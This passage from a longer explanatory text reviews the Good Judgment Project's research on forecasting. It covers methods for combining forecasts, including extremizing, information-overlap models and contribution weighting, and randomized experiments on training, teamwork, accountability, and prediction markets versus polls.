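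A more elaborate approach models how opinions change over time. But people update rarely and at irregular intervals, which leaves too little data for standard time-series methods. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) presents a statistical model for data with these gaps.

Forecasts can be weighted by person as well as by date. A forecaster with a weight of 2 counts as two people. The project based these weights partly on track records. Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question on a five-point scale. Baron and colleagues got better scores when they used these ratings as weights and ignored the people who rated themselves lowest.

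Track records take longer to collect, and they can mislead when people choose their own questions.

### Averaging and extremizing

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) proposed a formula for the last two steps that uses *log odds* instead of probabilities. An event with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log odds.

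With *N* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*_N, the formula averages the log odds and multiplies the average by a constant *a*:

*L* = *a* × (1/*N*) Σ ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)).

It then converts the result back to a probability:

combined forecast = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*L*)).

If *a* is 1, this is just an average. If *a* is greater than 1, it extremizes.

Suppose three people say 60%, 70% and 80%, and *a* is 2.5.

- Their log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.88.
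- Multiplying by 2.5 gives 2.20.
- Converting back gives a probability of about 90%.

The plain mean of the same three forecasts is 70%. On ACE's scale, the two compare as follows:

| Combined forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Extremized, 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Extremizing gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.64 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the expected score only if events that this crowd puts at 70% on average happen more than 80% of the time, which is halfway between the original and extremized forecasts.

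Baron and colleagues used a slightly different method. They averaged the probabilities first and then changed the average *p* to

*pᵃ* / (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*).

This also multiplies the log odds by *a*, but after averaging the probabilities. In the example it gives 89%. With the same constant, an average of 60% becomes 73%, an average of 80% becomes 97%, and 50% stays at 50%.

Averaging probabilities first can handle forecasts of 0% and 100%, whose log odds are infinite. Analysts who average log odds have to replace these forecasts with something like 0.1% and 99.9%, and even then a single reckless forecaster can have a lot of influence. If nine people say 40% and one says 99.9%, the plain mean is 46%, but averaging the log odds gives 58%. Extremizing with *a* = 2.5 then raises this to 69%, although nine of the ten thought the event unlikely.

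One can also extremize each forecast before averaging. Baron and colleagues found that this did worse, perhaps because it also exaggerates the forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. If two people say 80% and one says 30%, extremizing each forecast gives 97%, 97% and 11%, which average 68%. Extremizing their average instead gives 80%.

### Why averages are too cautious

Baron and colleagues first thought the problem came from the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the best possible forecast from the available evidence is 90%. A forecaster who errs upward can be off by at most 10 points, while one who errs downward can be off by as much as 90. If three people say 55%, 90% and 98.5%, the lowest and highest forecasts are equally far from 90% in log odds. But the mean of all three is 81%, because the low forecast lowers it much more than the high one raises it. Extremizing moves the average back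 toward 90%.

This explanation implies that the median needs no extremizing, since the middle forecast is still 90%. Averaging log odds would solve the problem too. But when Baron and colleagues extremized the median, its scores also improved, which puzzled them.

Their explanation was that forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone who has read two encouraging reports about a peace deal might consider it very likely if those reports were the only evidence. But there may be ten other reports, and some may be discouraging, so the forecaster says 60%. This is sensible and may well make the forecaster better calibrated.

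If a hundred people each read different reports and all say 60%, someone who knew everything they know could be much more confident than any of them. The average, 60%, matches the confidence of one typical forecaster, which is too low for the crowd as a whole.

If this caution multiplies everyone's log odds by some number *c* below 1, extremizing with *a* = 1/*c* cancels it out. For example, *a* = 2.5 would be right for forecasters who shrink their log odds to 40% of what they would otherwise be.

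Baron and colleagues illustrated both causes with data from the first season, in which 1,973 people made forecasts. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, they used self-ratings to split forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half. Then they looked for the constant that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Method | Best *a* | Score without extremizing | Score with best *a* | Improvement |
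|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 17% |

The pattern fits the theory. The mean needs more extremizing than the median because it suffers from both problems. Forecasts from self-described experts need less than other people's, presumably because these experts think they are missing less information and so hedge less.

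More surprisingly, the less expert half's average forecast was less accurate than the more expert half's before extremizing, but more accurate after it. Their cautious forecasts evidently contained plenty of information that plain averaging did not capture.

These improvements are probably somewhat too high, because Baron and colleagues chose each constant using the same questions they then scored it on. They also left out two questions, one because it was a near miss and the other because it seemed misleading. The crowd's mean on the second was on the wrong side of 50%, and dropping such a question favors extremizing, though one question among 80 can't explain gains this large. They found that leaving out any single question barely changed the best constants, so the result didn't depend on any one outcome.

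The explanation also depends on an assumption they did not test, that forecasters are equally likely to err on either side of the best possible forecast. This assumption fails when a crowd shares a mistaken belief.

As another solution, Baron and colleagues suggest asking people how likely they would be to get the answer right if they had all the available information. Draper's team asked its participants something similar. But people would have to guess how much information they are missing, which adds a new source of error.

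### Forecasters with different pieces of the evidence

How much to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show this with a coin example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should say there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed.

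Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two people each see it land heads once. Each puts the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3, because the second person adds no information. If they watched separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice. A two-headed coin always does that and a fair coin does it a quarter of the time, so the combined forecast should be 4/5.

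The odds are 2 to 1 if the two people saw the same flip and 4 to 1 if they saw different ones, so the ideal constant is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Both people say 2/3 either way, so no one can tell from the forecasts which case it is. Anyone who combines forecasts has to assume something about how much the evidence overlaps.

The *partial-information model* in the same paper extends this idea to larger groups. It treats the evidence about an event as a pool of small pieces, some for and some against, and the event happens if the total comes out in favor. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces and gives the correct probability for someone who has seen just those, so forecasts differ only because people have seen different evidence.

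Suppose there are *N* forecasters, each of whom has seen a fraction *δ* of the evidence, and any two of them share a fraction *λ* of what each has seen. The model then multiplies their average by

*γ* × √(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*).

(The average here is of "probit scores", which behave much like log odds.) For five forecasters who have each seen 10% of the evidence and who average 60%, the formula gives these results:

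| Share of evidence that any two have in common | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 96% |
| Half | 1.7 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |
| All | 1 | 60% |

The best way to combine forecasts depends heavily on how much information the forecasters share. If they share none, the best method is close to a weighted vote, a little like Draper's rule of counting how many people lean each way. Forecasters who share all their information make identical forecasts, so there is no reason to extremize.

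The model can also explain why the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. Team members are well informed and work together, so each member's forecast already reflects most of what the others know.

If forecasters knew more but the overlap in their information stayed the same, their combined forecast would need more extremizing, because the group as a whole would know more. But well-informed forecasters almost inevitably share much of their information. If two people have each seen 80% of the evidence, at least three-quarters of what each has seen must be shared.

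Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the second season. They estimated the overlap for each event from the forecasts alone, so they could not have tuned it to the outcomes. On ACE's scale, the plain mean scored 0.264, the average of log odds 0.256, and the model 0.246.

The 7% improvement over the plain mean is small, which makes sense if superforecasters need little extremizing, but it also makes the exercise a weak test of the theory. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, and the researchers presented it as a simple demonstration. Applying the model to people who worked alone would be a better test, since the model predicts a larger gain for them.

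### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Extremizing makes a forecast worse when there is no missing information to make up for. If a thousand people all know that a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, their average of 60% is correct, and extremizing it to 73% adds error. Real questions also contain some uncertainty that no amount of reading can remove. This uncertainty usually shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the best extremizing constant for a question probably changes while the question is open.

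A crowd can also be overconfident to begin with, and extremizing its forecasts would add to the error. After the first season, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best constant was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. A constant of 0.5, for example, turns an average of 90% into 75%.

The standard formula can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% even when 50% was never a reasonable starting point. Suppose coups happen in 5% of cases like the one in question. Two people have each seen a separate sign of trouble, and each says 15%. Each sign has more than tripled the odds, so together they multiply the odds by about 11, which brings the probability to 37%. The standard formula with *a* = 2 gives 3%, which is below the original 5% even though both signs pointed to a higher risk.

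Later work measures how far forecasts have moved from a prior, the probability assigned before anyone looks at the details of the case. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes moving forecasts away from this prior as the more precise form of extremizing. This distinction matters for a tournament like ACE, where most of the events IARPA asked about did not happen. But someone has to choose the prior, and it is often unclear which past cases are similar enough to base it on.

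Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that the same problem affects forecasts of quantities other than probabilities. They argue that a weighted average of such forecasts does not really pool the forecasters' information, and they propose moving the average further from the value one would have expected beforehand. If an economy usually grows by 2% a year and three economists with separate pieces of good news each predict 3%, the best combined forecast is probably above 3%, but any weighted average of their predictions is 3%.

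*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number, the constant, to choose freely. An analyst with enough freedom can make a method fit old questions very well without improving it on new ones. Satopää, Baron and colleagues, who worked with data from more than 1,300 experts, reply in effect that a formula with only one such number is hard to overfit.

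A single extremizing constant chosen on 80 questions probably doesn't overfit them, because one number can't memorize the answers. The greater risk is that it won't suit a different group of forecasters. In Baron and colleagues' data, the best constant ranged from 1.78 to 3.08 within a single season, depending on who was forecasting and whether the forecasts were combined by mean or median. Applying a published value of 2.5 to a close-knit group of experts could easily make their forecasts worse.

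### Weighting people by what they add

Extremizing treats the crowd as a whole. Another way to improve on the average is to identify the people who make it better. Budescu and Chen (2014) did this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* by comparing how well the crowd did with and without each person.

Suppose four people forecast an event that then happens. They say 90%, 60%, 60% and 30%, so their mean is 60%, which scores 0.32.

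- Without the person who said 90%, the mean is 50% and scores 0.50. That person improved the crowd's score by 0.18.
- Without the person who said 30%, the mean is 70% and scores 0.18. That person made the crowd's score worse by 0.14.
- Without either of the people who said 60%, the mean is still 60%. They contributed nothing.

A person's *contribution* is the average of these differences across the resolved questions they answered. The method drops everyone whose contribution is negative. For new questions, it averages the remaining people's forecasts, weighted in proportion to their contributions.

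A forecaster can be accurate without improving the crowd's forecast. If everyone says 90% and the event happens, everyone gets an excellent score but nobody's contribution is above zero. To make a large contribution, a forecaster has to be right when the crowd is wrong. Budescu and Chen thought contribution would identify knowledge better than accuracy does, since people who read the same news tend to succeed and fail together.

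They tested the method on forecasts from the ACES team's public website, where 1,233 people had made forecasts about 104 events. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, of whom about 220 had positive contributions. To predict each event, they calculated the weights from the other 103. Converted to ACE's scale, the results were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weighting | 0.235 |
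| Plain mean of people with positive contributions | 0.271 |
| Plain mean of all 420 | 0.325 |
| Best 220 by past score, weighted by score | 0.399 |
| All 420, weighted by past score | 0.453 |

Contribution weighting beat the plain mean by 28%. Most of that gain came from excluding forecasters with negative contributions, since weighting the remaining forecasters equally still beat the mean by 17%.

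The Good Judgment Project may still have been right to use track records, despite the poor results for past scores. The 420 people had answered an average of only 23 questions each and had chosen which ones, so their raw scores depended partly on how easy their questions were. Contributions are less sensitive to question difficulty, because it is hard to improve on the crowd when the crowd already knows the answer.

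The 28% improvement also depends on the scoring rule. Budescu and Chen describe their repeat of the analysis with logarithmic scores as a replication, and the weighted crowd did still come out ahead, but the improvement was only about 7%.

Leaving out one event at a time also has a weakness, because the weights for an event in March may depend on how people did in June, which no real forecaster could know. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a second test on 90 later events, calculating the weights only from questions that had already resolved. They report an improvement of 39%, but applying their formula to the average scores they give yields about 26%. The weighted crowd beat the plain mean on 71 of the 90 events, although it did worse on the 16 about economics.

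They also applied the method to professional economists, using 13 years of forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. It improved inflation forecasts by about 7%, but weighting can't help much when none of the forecasters knows anything useful. For economic growth, both the weighted and the plain average scored worse than giving equal probabilities to all seven ranges of growth.

The best inflation forecasts came from a plain average of six people's forecasts, which beat the full crowd by 11%. Averages of fewer than three people did worse than the crowd. But Budescu and Chen found that six was best by looking at the results, so it is a poor guide to how many experts to choose next time.

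Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to data from a multi-year tournament. In slides about this work, Chen wrote that contribution weighting works best when forecasters have had training or worked in teams. This makes sense because the method can only select existing expertise. But teammates share information, so someone who repeats a teammate's good idea will appear to contribute as much as the person who had it.

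### The public data and what they can't settle

Researchers outside the Good Judgment Project can use its forecasts. The dataset covers several years of mostly political and economic questions, such as who would win Afghanistan's presidential election in April 2014. It includes the probabilities people reported and how the questions turned out. It also distinguishes between untrained forecasters, trained forecasters, teams and superforecasters, so researchers can test a method on one kind of crowd at a time. Budescu and Chen published the data for their study separately, as a spreadsheet.

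In *Combining Forecasts Using Ensemble Learning* (2018), the outside researcher Masnadi-Shirazi applied a machine learning technique called boosting to the forecasts of 338 untrained people on 88 yes-or-no questions. Boosting builds a group by repeatedly adding whichever member best makes up for the group's remaining mistakes. One version takes a weighted sum of people's log odds, with weights learned from their past forecasts.

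Masnadi-Shirazi counted how often each method was on the wrong side of 50%. The plain average was wrong on 9 of the 88 questions. The log-odds version of boosting was wrong on 6 and needed only about 26 of the 338 people. As in Budescu and Chen's first test, he trained the method on all the questions except the one it was predicting.

A difference of three questions could easily be luck. Counting wrong calls also treats 51% and 99% the same, which ignores most of what matters about a probability. Extremizing never moves a forecast across 50%, so this count can't show any benefit from it.

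The comparison with individuals is even less informative, because Masnadi-Shirazi counted every question a forecaster left unanswered as an error, but treated the same missing answers as 50% when he combined forecasts by averaging. By his count, the best single forecaster was wrong on 30 questions and the average one on 76.

Researchers can also use such data to learn why one method beats another. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of methods, including plain averages, weighted averages and markets. Its model separates bias (errors that lean consistently in one direction), noise (random errors) and information. Methods with similar scores may have different strengths, and a method that mainly removes noise will do little for a crowd whose members all make the same mistake.

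Reanalyzing one tournament can't settle some questions about how to combine forecasts. When many researchers try many methods on the same few hundred forecasting questions, some methods will do well by chance, and those are the most likely to be published. Cross-validation that leaves out one question at a time doesn't prevent this, because researchers already know which approaches have worked on these questions.

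The questions are also related. Whether Greece would leave the European Union and whether Italy would default on its debt both depended on the same financial crisis. If a forecaster got one right by understanding the crisis, the other was not really a new test. A hundred related questions may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

The results also come from particular crowds, made up mostly of volunteers. The coin example shows that the right constant depends on what the forecasters have in common, which could be very different for analysts who share an office and read the same classified reports. Finding the right constant for those analysts would require scoring their forecasts on new questions.

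The contest is still the best evidence for the Good Judgment Project's algorithm as a whole, because the project had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the answers. Later analysts can remove one step from the algorithm and see how the score changes, but they can't determine what the same people would have forecast if they had been trained differently or had teammates to argue with.

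## Randomized experiments on training, teamwork and prediction markets

The Good Judgment Project also ran experiments in which it randomly chose which of its volunteers received training or teammates. People who choose to take a course or join a discussion group are probably keener than people who don't, and keen people may forecast better anyway. Random assignment spreads them about evenly among the groups, so if one group does better by more than luck can explain, the cause must be something the project did.

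### The design

The first season began with 2,246 people. Mellers and colleagues crossed three training conditions (none, a course on scenarios or a course on probability) with four ways of working:

- alone;
- alone, but with a view of the spread of other people's forecasts;
- in a team of up to 25 people, who could talk on a website;
- in a prediction market.

That makes twelve groups. Crossing the conditions lets researchers use the same volunteers to test whether training helps, whether teams help, and whether training helps more in a team than alone.

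The market groups had 653 people. The other 1,593, in nine groups of about 177 each, stated their probabilities directly, a method researchers call a *prediction poll*. The two seasons produced 199 questions with known outcomes, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average; one closed after two days and another after 418.

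To get paid, people had to answer at least 25 questions in a season. The payment rose from $150 in the first season to $250 in the second, plus $100 for coming back. Each group had its own leaderboard, so people competed against others working under the same conditions. Team members also saw a team score, which was the median of the members' scores. Mellers and colleagues chose the median over the mean to encourage harmony. (One reckless teammate can ruin a mean but barely moves a median.)

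Only 7% of participants dropped out in the first season and 3% in the second. Heavy dropout could have biased the results. If a dull training course had driven away the less committed participants, the trained group would have looked better even if the training didn't help.

For the second season, the project dropped the scenario course and the condition in which people saw the crowd's forecasts, and cut teams to at most 15 people. It started with 1,648 people, 943 of them in the polls. People whose condition still existed stayed in it. The project randomly reassigned those who had seen the crowd's forecasts to work alone or in a team, and those who had taken the scenario course to no training or probability training. It also took the five best forecasters from each of the twelve groups and put these 60 people in elite teams. Because every group lost the same number of top performers, this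 shouldn't have biased the comparisons among those who remained.

Some of the "untrained" people in the second season had therefore taken the scenario course a year earlier. That probably improved their forecasts, so the second-season results may understate the effect of training. Returning forecasters also made up 86% of the second season's participants, so that season tested the methods on new questions but mostly on the same people.

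### What 45 minutes of training did

Both courses took about 45 minutes at the start of the season, and forecasters could go back to them later. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and to draw decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the scenario course as very similar to training that intelligence analysts already received.

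The probability course used the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. A comparison class is a set of similar past cases. On the Berlusconi question, a trained forecaster might start with how long Italian governments last on average. If the average were 16 months, and a government were equally likely to fall at any time, about 22% would fall within four months. The forecaster would then adjust for what was different this time, such as the debt crisis. Berlusconi resigned that November, so anyone who stayed at 22% without adjusting would have scored about 1.22, where 2 is the worst possible score.

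The table gives the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life during the first season.

| Way of working | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, with a view of the crowd | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Probability training reduced the scores of people working alone by 10%. For someone who always gives the same probability to whatever ends up happening, a drop from 0.40 to 0.36 means raising that probability from about 55% to about 58%. The improvement is small but worthwhile, since the training took 45 minutes and the effect lasted the whole season.

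Training improved both calibration and resolution. Everyone was overconfident, particularly when they claimed certainty, but untrained forecasters were more so. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people making a confident forecast early and not updating it.

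Chang and colleagues followed the effect of training over all four seasons. They included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions.

| Season | Untrained people | Their score | Trained people | Their score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
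| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The effect was modest but appeared every time. The average trained forecaster did better than about 73% of untrained ones in the second season and about 61% in the fourth, after adjusting for question difficulty and assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

Mellers and colleagues found the scenario course less effective than the probability course, while Chang and colleagues, using a smaller sample, found no difference between the two.

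The 30-question threshold could bias the comparison, because the project assigned people to groups at random before anyone knew who would reach it. In the first season, 152 untrained people reached it, but only 119 and 113 people in the two trained groups did. Mellers and colleagues also found that trained people attempted fewer questions that season. If the less committed trained forecasters fell below the threshold, those left in the sample were unusually committed, which could explain part of their advantage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the groups were about equal in size in the second season, when training had its largest effect.

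### The CHAMPS KNOW curriculum

The project rewrote the course as it went along. It merged scenario and probability training in the second season, then introduced a longer list of advice in the third under the name CHAMPS KNOW:

- **CHAMPS** covers reasoning: comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts, mathematical and statistical models, post-mortems on past forecasts, and selecting the right questions to answer.
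- **KNOW** covers politics: knowing the power players and what they want, the norms and protocols of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards such as accidents.

In the fourth season, trained forecasters submitted 6,714 explanations and could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Explanations that mentioned comparison classes accompanied significantly better forecasts, while those that mentioned post-mortems or other perspectives accompanied worse ones. Post-mortems probably did so because people usually conduct them after a bad forecast. When Chang and colleagues excluded those two principles, the remaining advice on reasoning was associated with better accuracy, but the remaining advice on politics was not.

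This is weak evidence about which parts of the course worked, because forecasters chose which principles to use. People who think to look up comparison classes may be better forecasters for other reasons. Training also helped less after the project added the political advice (6% and 7%, compared with 10% to 12% before), but the questions and many of the people had also changed.

Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. In the second season, untrained veterans scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third they did slightly worse than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, and trained people updated more. In the first season, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people. Chang and colleagues found that this extra updating accounted for a significant part of the training effect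 in the first and third seasons, but not in the second or fourth.

Better individual forecasts don't necessarily produce a better average. In the fourth season, the project's researchers compared the plain averages of trained and untrained people's forecasts. The trained average scored 0.28 and the untrained 0.27, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Averaging already cancels many individual errors, and these may be largely the ones that training removes. If so, training is much more useful to an agency that relies on a single analyst than to one that averages several hundred forecasts.

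### The case for keeping forecasters apart

Psychologists disagreed about whether forecasters should talk to each other. The argument for keeping them apart is that independent people make different mistakes, which cancel when one averages their forecasts. If 15 people's errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has only about 7% of one person's typical squared error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it has about 35%. In general, the fraction is

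(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of people and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors. Conversation can raise the correlation, because people defer to a confident colleague or copy one another. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect information that only one member has, and some members let the others do the work.

The argument for teams is that people can share news, correct each other's mistakes and motivate each other. A compromise is to let people work alone but show them the crowd's forecasts. This gives them useful information without the discussion, but they may simply copy the crowd.

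Teams were the most accurate. Among people without training, those working alone scored 0.40 in the middle weeks, those who saw the crowd's forecasts scored 0.39, and team members scored 0.33 (lower is better). Mellers and colleagues concluded that the results strongly contradicted what advocates of independence expected. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2 in both seasons), though good forecasters may have had more to say.

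These scores measure how accurate each person was, while the case for independence is about the accuracy of the average. On a yes-or-no question, the two are related as follows:

average of individual scores = score of the average forecast + 2 × variance of the forecasts.

If teammates talk until they all settle on their average forecast, the variance among their forecasts falls to zero and their typical score improves, but the average forecast stays the same. A team could therefore improve its members' scores by agreeing, without learning anything.

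People who could see the crowd's forecasts could have copied the average without any discussion, yet they did only slightly better than people who saw nothing. This partial check suggests that agreement is unlikely to explain most of the teams' advantage. The comparison with prediction markets provides better evidence because it scored combined forecasts. The most accurate method in that experiment was to have people forecast in teams and then combine their forecasts with a statistical algorithm, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

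Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an advantage of about 10%, teamwork and prediction markets with another 10%, and the algorithms for combining forecasts with 35%. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because some of the improvement in individuals' forecasts disappears when the forecasts are averaged.

### Were teams just better informed by the calendar?

The scores of untrained people in different weeks suggest that team members' advantage did not come from forecasting later or updating more often, when more news was available.

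| Season and way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1, with a view of the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Each column covers forecasts made during the same stage of a question, so neither group had months of extra news. Teams did better in every column. In the first season, their advantage over people working alone grew from 0.02 in the first week to 0.09 in the last, which would fit with teams helping by finding and discussing news as it arrives.

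Team members updated slightly more often than people working alone, averaging 1.5 forecasts per question in the first season compared with 1.3. Mellers and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding two variables to their statistical model, the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. The effects of teams and training remained significant in both seasons. The test is useful but not conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of updating at random. The number of forecasts also doesn't measure how good the updates were.

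The benefits of training and teamwork partly overlapped in the second season. Untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, and training improved accuracy less for people in teams. In the last week of a question, trained and untrained teams both scored 0.16.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the team effect. First, every team, including the "untrained" ones, received extra instruction in explaining forecasts, criticizing constructively and holding one another to high standards of evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of that instruction. Second, the significance tests treat each team member as an independent observation, although teammates influence each other. Roughly 500 people in teams of up to 25 make only a little over 20 teams, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 500 people working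 independently. The effect did appear again in the second season, with smaller teams and new questions.

### Scoring people on results or on methods

In its fourth season, the project tested whether it is better to judge forecasters by their results or by how they work. Many psychologists favor judging methods, because pressure to get results can make people anxious and defensive. Judging methods seems especially fair in forecasting, where someone can reason well and still be unlucky.

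The experiment had 1,850 participants and 137 questions. Everyone took a 90-minute version of the CHAMPS KNOW course. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- *Outcome accountability*: the project judged forecasters only on accuracy.
- *Process accountability*: it judged them only on how they worked. Half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and reading news stories. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were.
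- *Hybrid accountability*: accuracy and process counted equally.

The plain average of the outcome group's forecasts scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the hybrid group and 0.33 for the process group. The difference between individuals in the outcome and process groups was smaller and only just significant. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate later.

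This result supports scoring analysts on accuracy, but differences in feedback may explain part of it. People in the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. People in the process group learned how events turned out but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended, so they may have done worse partly because they had less help learning from their mistakes.

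Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the process group's explanations, 9.9% of the hybrid group's and 8.2% of the outcome group's. These changes made the readers' forecasts more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for all three groups' explanations. An agency that wants analysts to learn from each other has some reason to reward good explanations as well as accuracy. The hybrid group gained most of this benefit with little loss of accuracy.

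The project also had a group with no accountability, whose average forecast scored 0.41. The researchers did not randomly assign people to this group from the same pool as the others. Its members had joined after seeing media coverage of the project and had no training, so either of these differences, or the lack of accountability, could explain the group's much worse score.

### Markets against polls

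Economists have good theoretical reasons to expect prediction markets to beat polls. Traders can profit by acting on what they know, and they have a reason to stay out when they know nothing. In Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, Tetlock said that in theory markets should "always win".

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets with prediction polls in a randomized experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The project ranked market participants by their earnings and poll participants, who worked either alone or in teams, by Brier score.

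The markets were *continuous double auctions*, which work like a stock exchange. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when two offers match. If the best offer to buy is 62 cents and the best offer to sell is 65 cents, there is no trade until a buyer raises their offer or a seller lowers theirs. DAGGRE's automated market maker avoided this problem.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the markets once Atanasov and colleagues weighted the forecasts by date and track record and recalibrated the result for over- or underconfidence.

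Comparing the markets with polls combined by the algorithm is fairer than comparing them with a plain mean of the polls, because trading makes similar adjustments to the algorithm's. A market's price reflects recent trades rather than last month's opinions, successful traders have more to bet with, and anyone who thinks the price is too cautious can profit by moving it. A plain mean counts an outdated guess from a careless forecaster as much as a new forecast from an excellent one.

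It is less helpful for an organization that is just starting out, which has no track records for weighting people and no resolved questions for choosing how much to recalibrate. Based on the experiment, a market is a better choice than a plain average until the organization has both.

The polls had their biggest advantage over the markets at the beginning of questions that stayed open for a long time. One likely reason is that a bet ties up a trader's money until the question resolves. A contract that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar is a good deal if it pays next week, but much less attractive if it pays in ten months, because the trader could use the money for many other bets in the meantime. Mistaken prices on distant events can therefore last a long time. Forecasters in a poll don't have to tie up money to correct a long-range forecast.

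Thin trading may also have hurt the markets. With a few hundred traders and more than a hundred questions, some questions will attract little interest. In earlier laboratory experiments, which also had few traders, Healy and colleagues (2010) found that double auctions did worse than repeated polls when the information was complex.

IARPA concluded in *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* that opinion surveys, when combined with the algorithms that ACE produced, surpassed prediction markets as the best way to collect probabilities. Without the algorithms, the markets did better.

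### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared prices in a prediction market with the traders' own stated beliefs. Before placing each order, traders had to say how likely they thought the event was, so both methods drew on the same people.

The traders' stated beliefs, aggregated with algorithms that earlier research had validated, were at least as accurate as the market prices. Combining beliefs and prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so Dana and colleagues concluded that the prices did not reflect everything the traders knew.

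This can happen because a trade reveals only part of what someone thinks. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 65% likely and another who thinks it is 95% likely may both buy the same amount if they have little money left or don't like risk, but asking each of them for a probability reveals the difference.

The experiment is better evidence for asking traders to state their beliefs as well than for closing the market. The market may still have been necessary, since the traders could learn from its prices before they stated their beliefs, and they may have read the news more carefully because they had bets to win.

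*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the choice of forecasters matters more than the choice between markets and polls. The study compared a prediction market with team polls, using both large ordinary crowds and small elite ones. The small elite crowds were more accurate, while the market and the polls were statistically tied. The study also found that continuous double auctions, the kind of market the 2017 experiment had compared with polls, did worse than markets with an automated market maker, especially on questions with little trading.

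### The play-money objection

The Good Judgment Project's traders bet with play money. Seer's *An article shows a method over performing prediction market* argues that this makes the comparison by Dana and colleagues invalid, because traders competed only for a leaderboard place and an invitation to join a group of forecasters. Seer provides prediction markets, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The theory that markets should win depends on traders gaining when they are right and losing when they are wrong. Real money might also attract better-informed traders, who could bet large amounts when they were confident.

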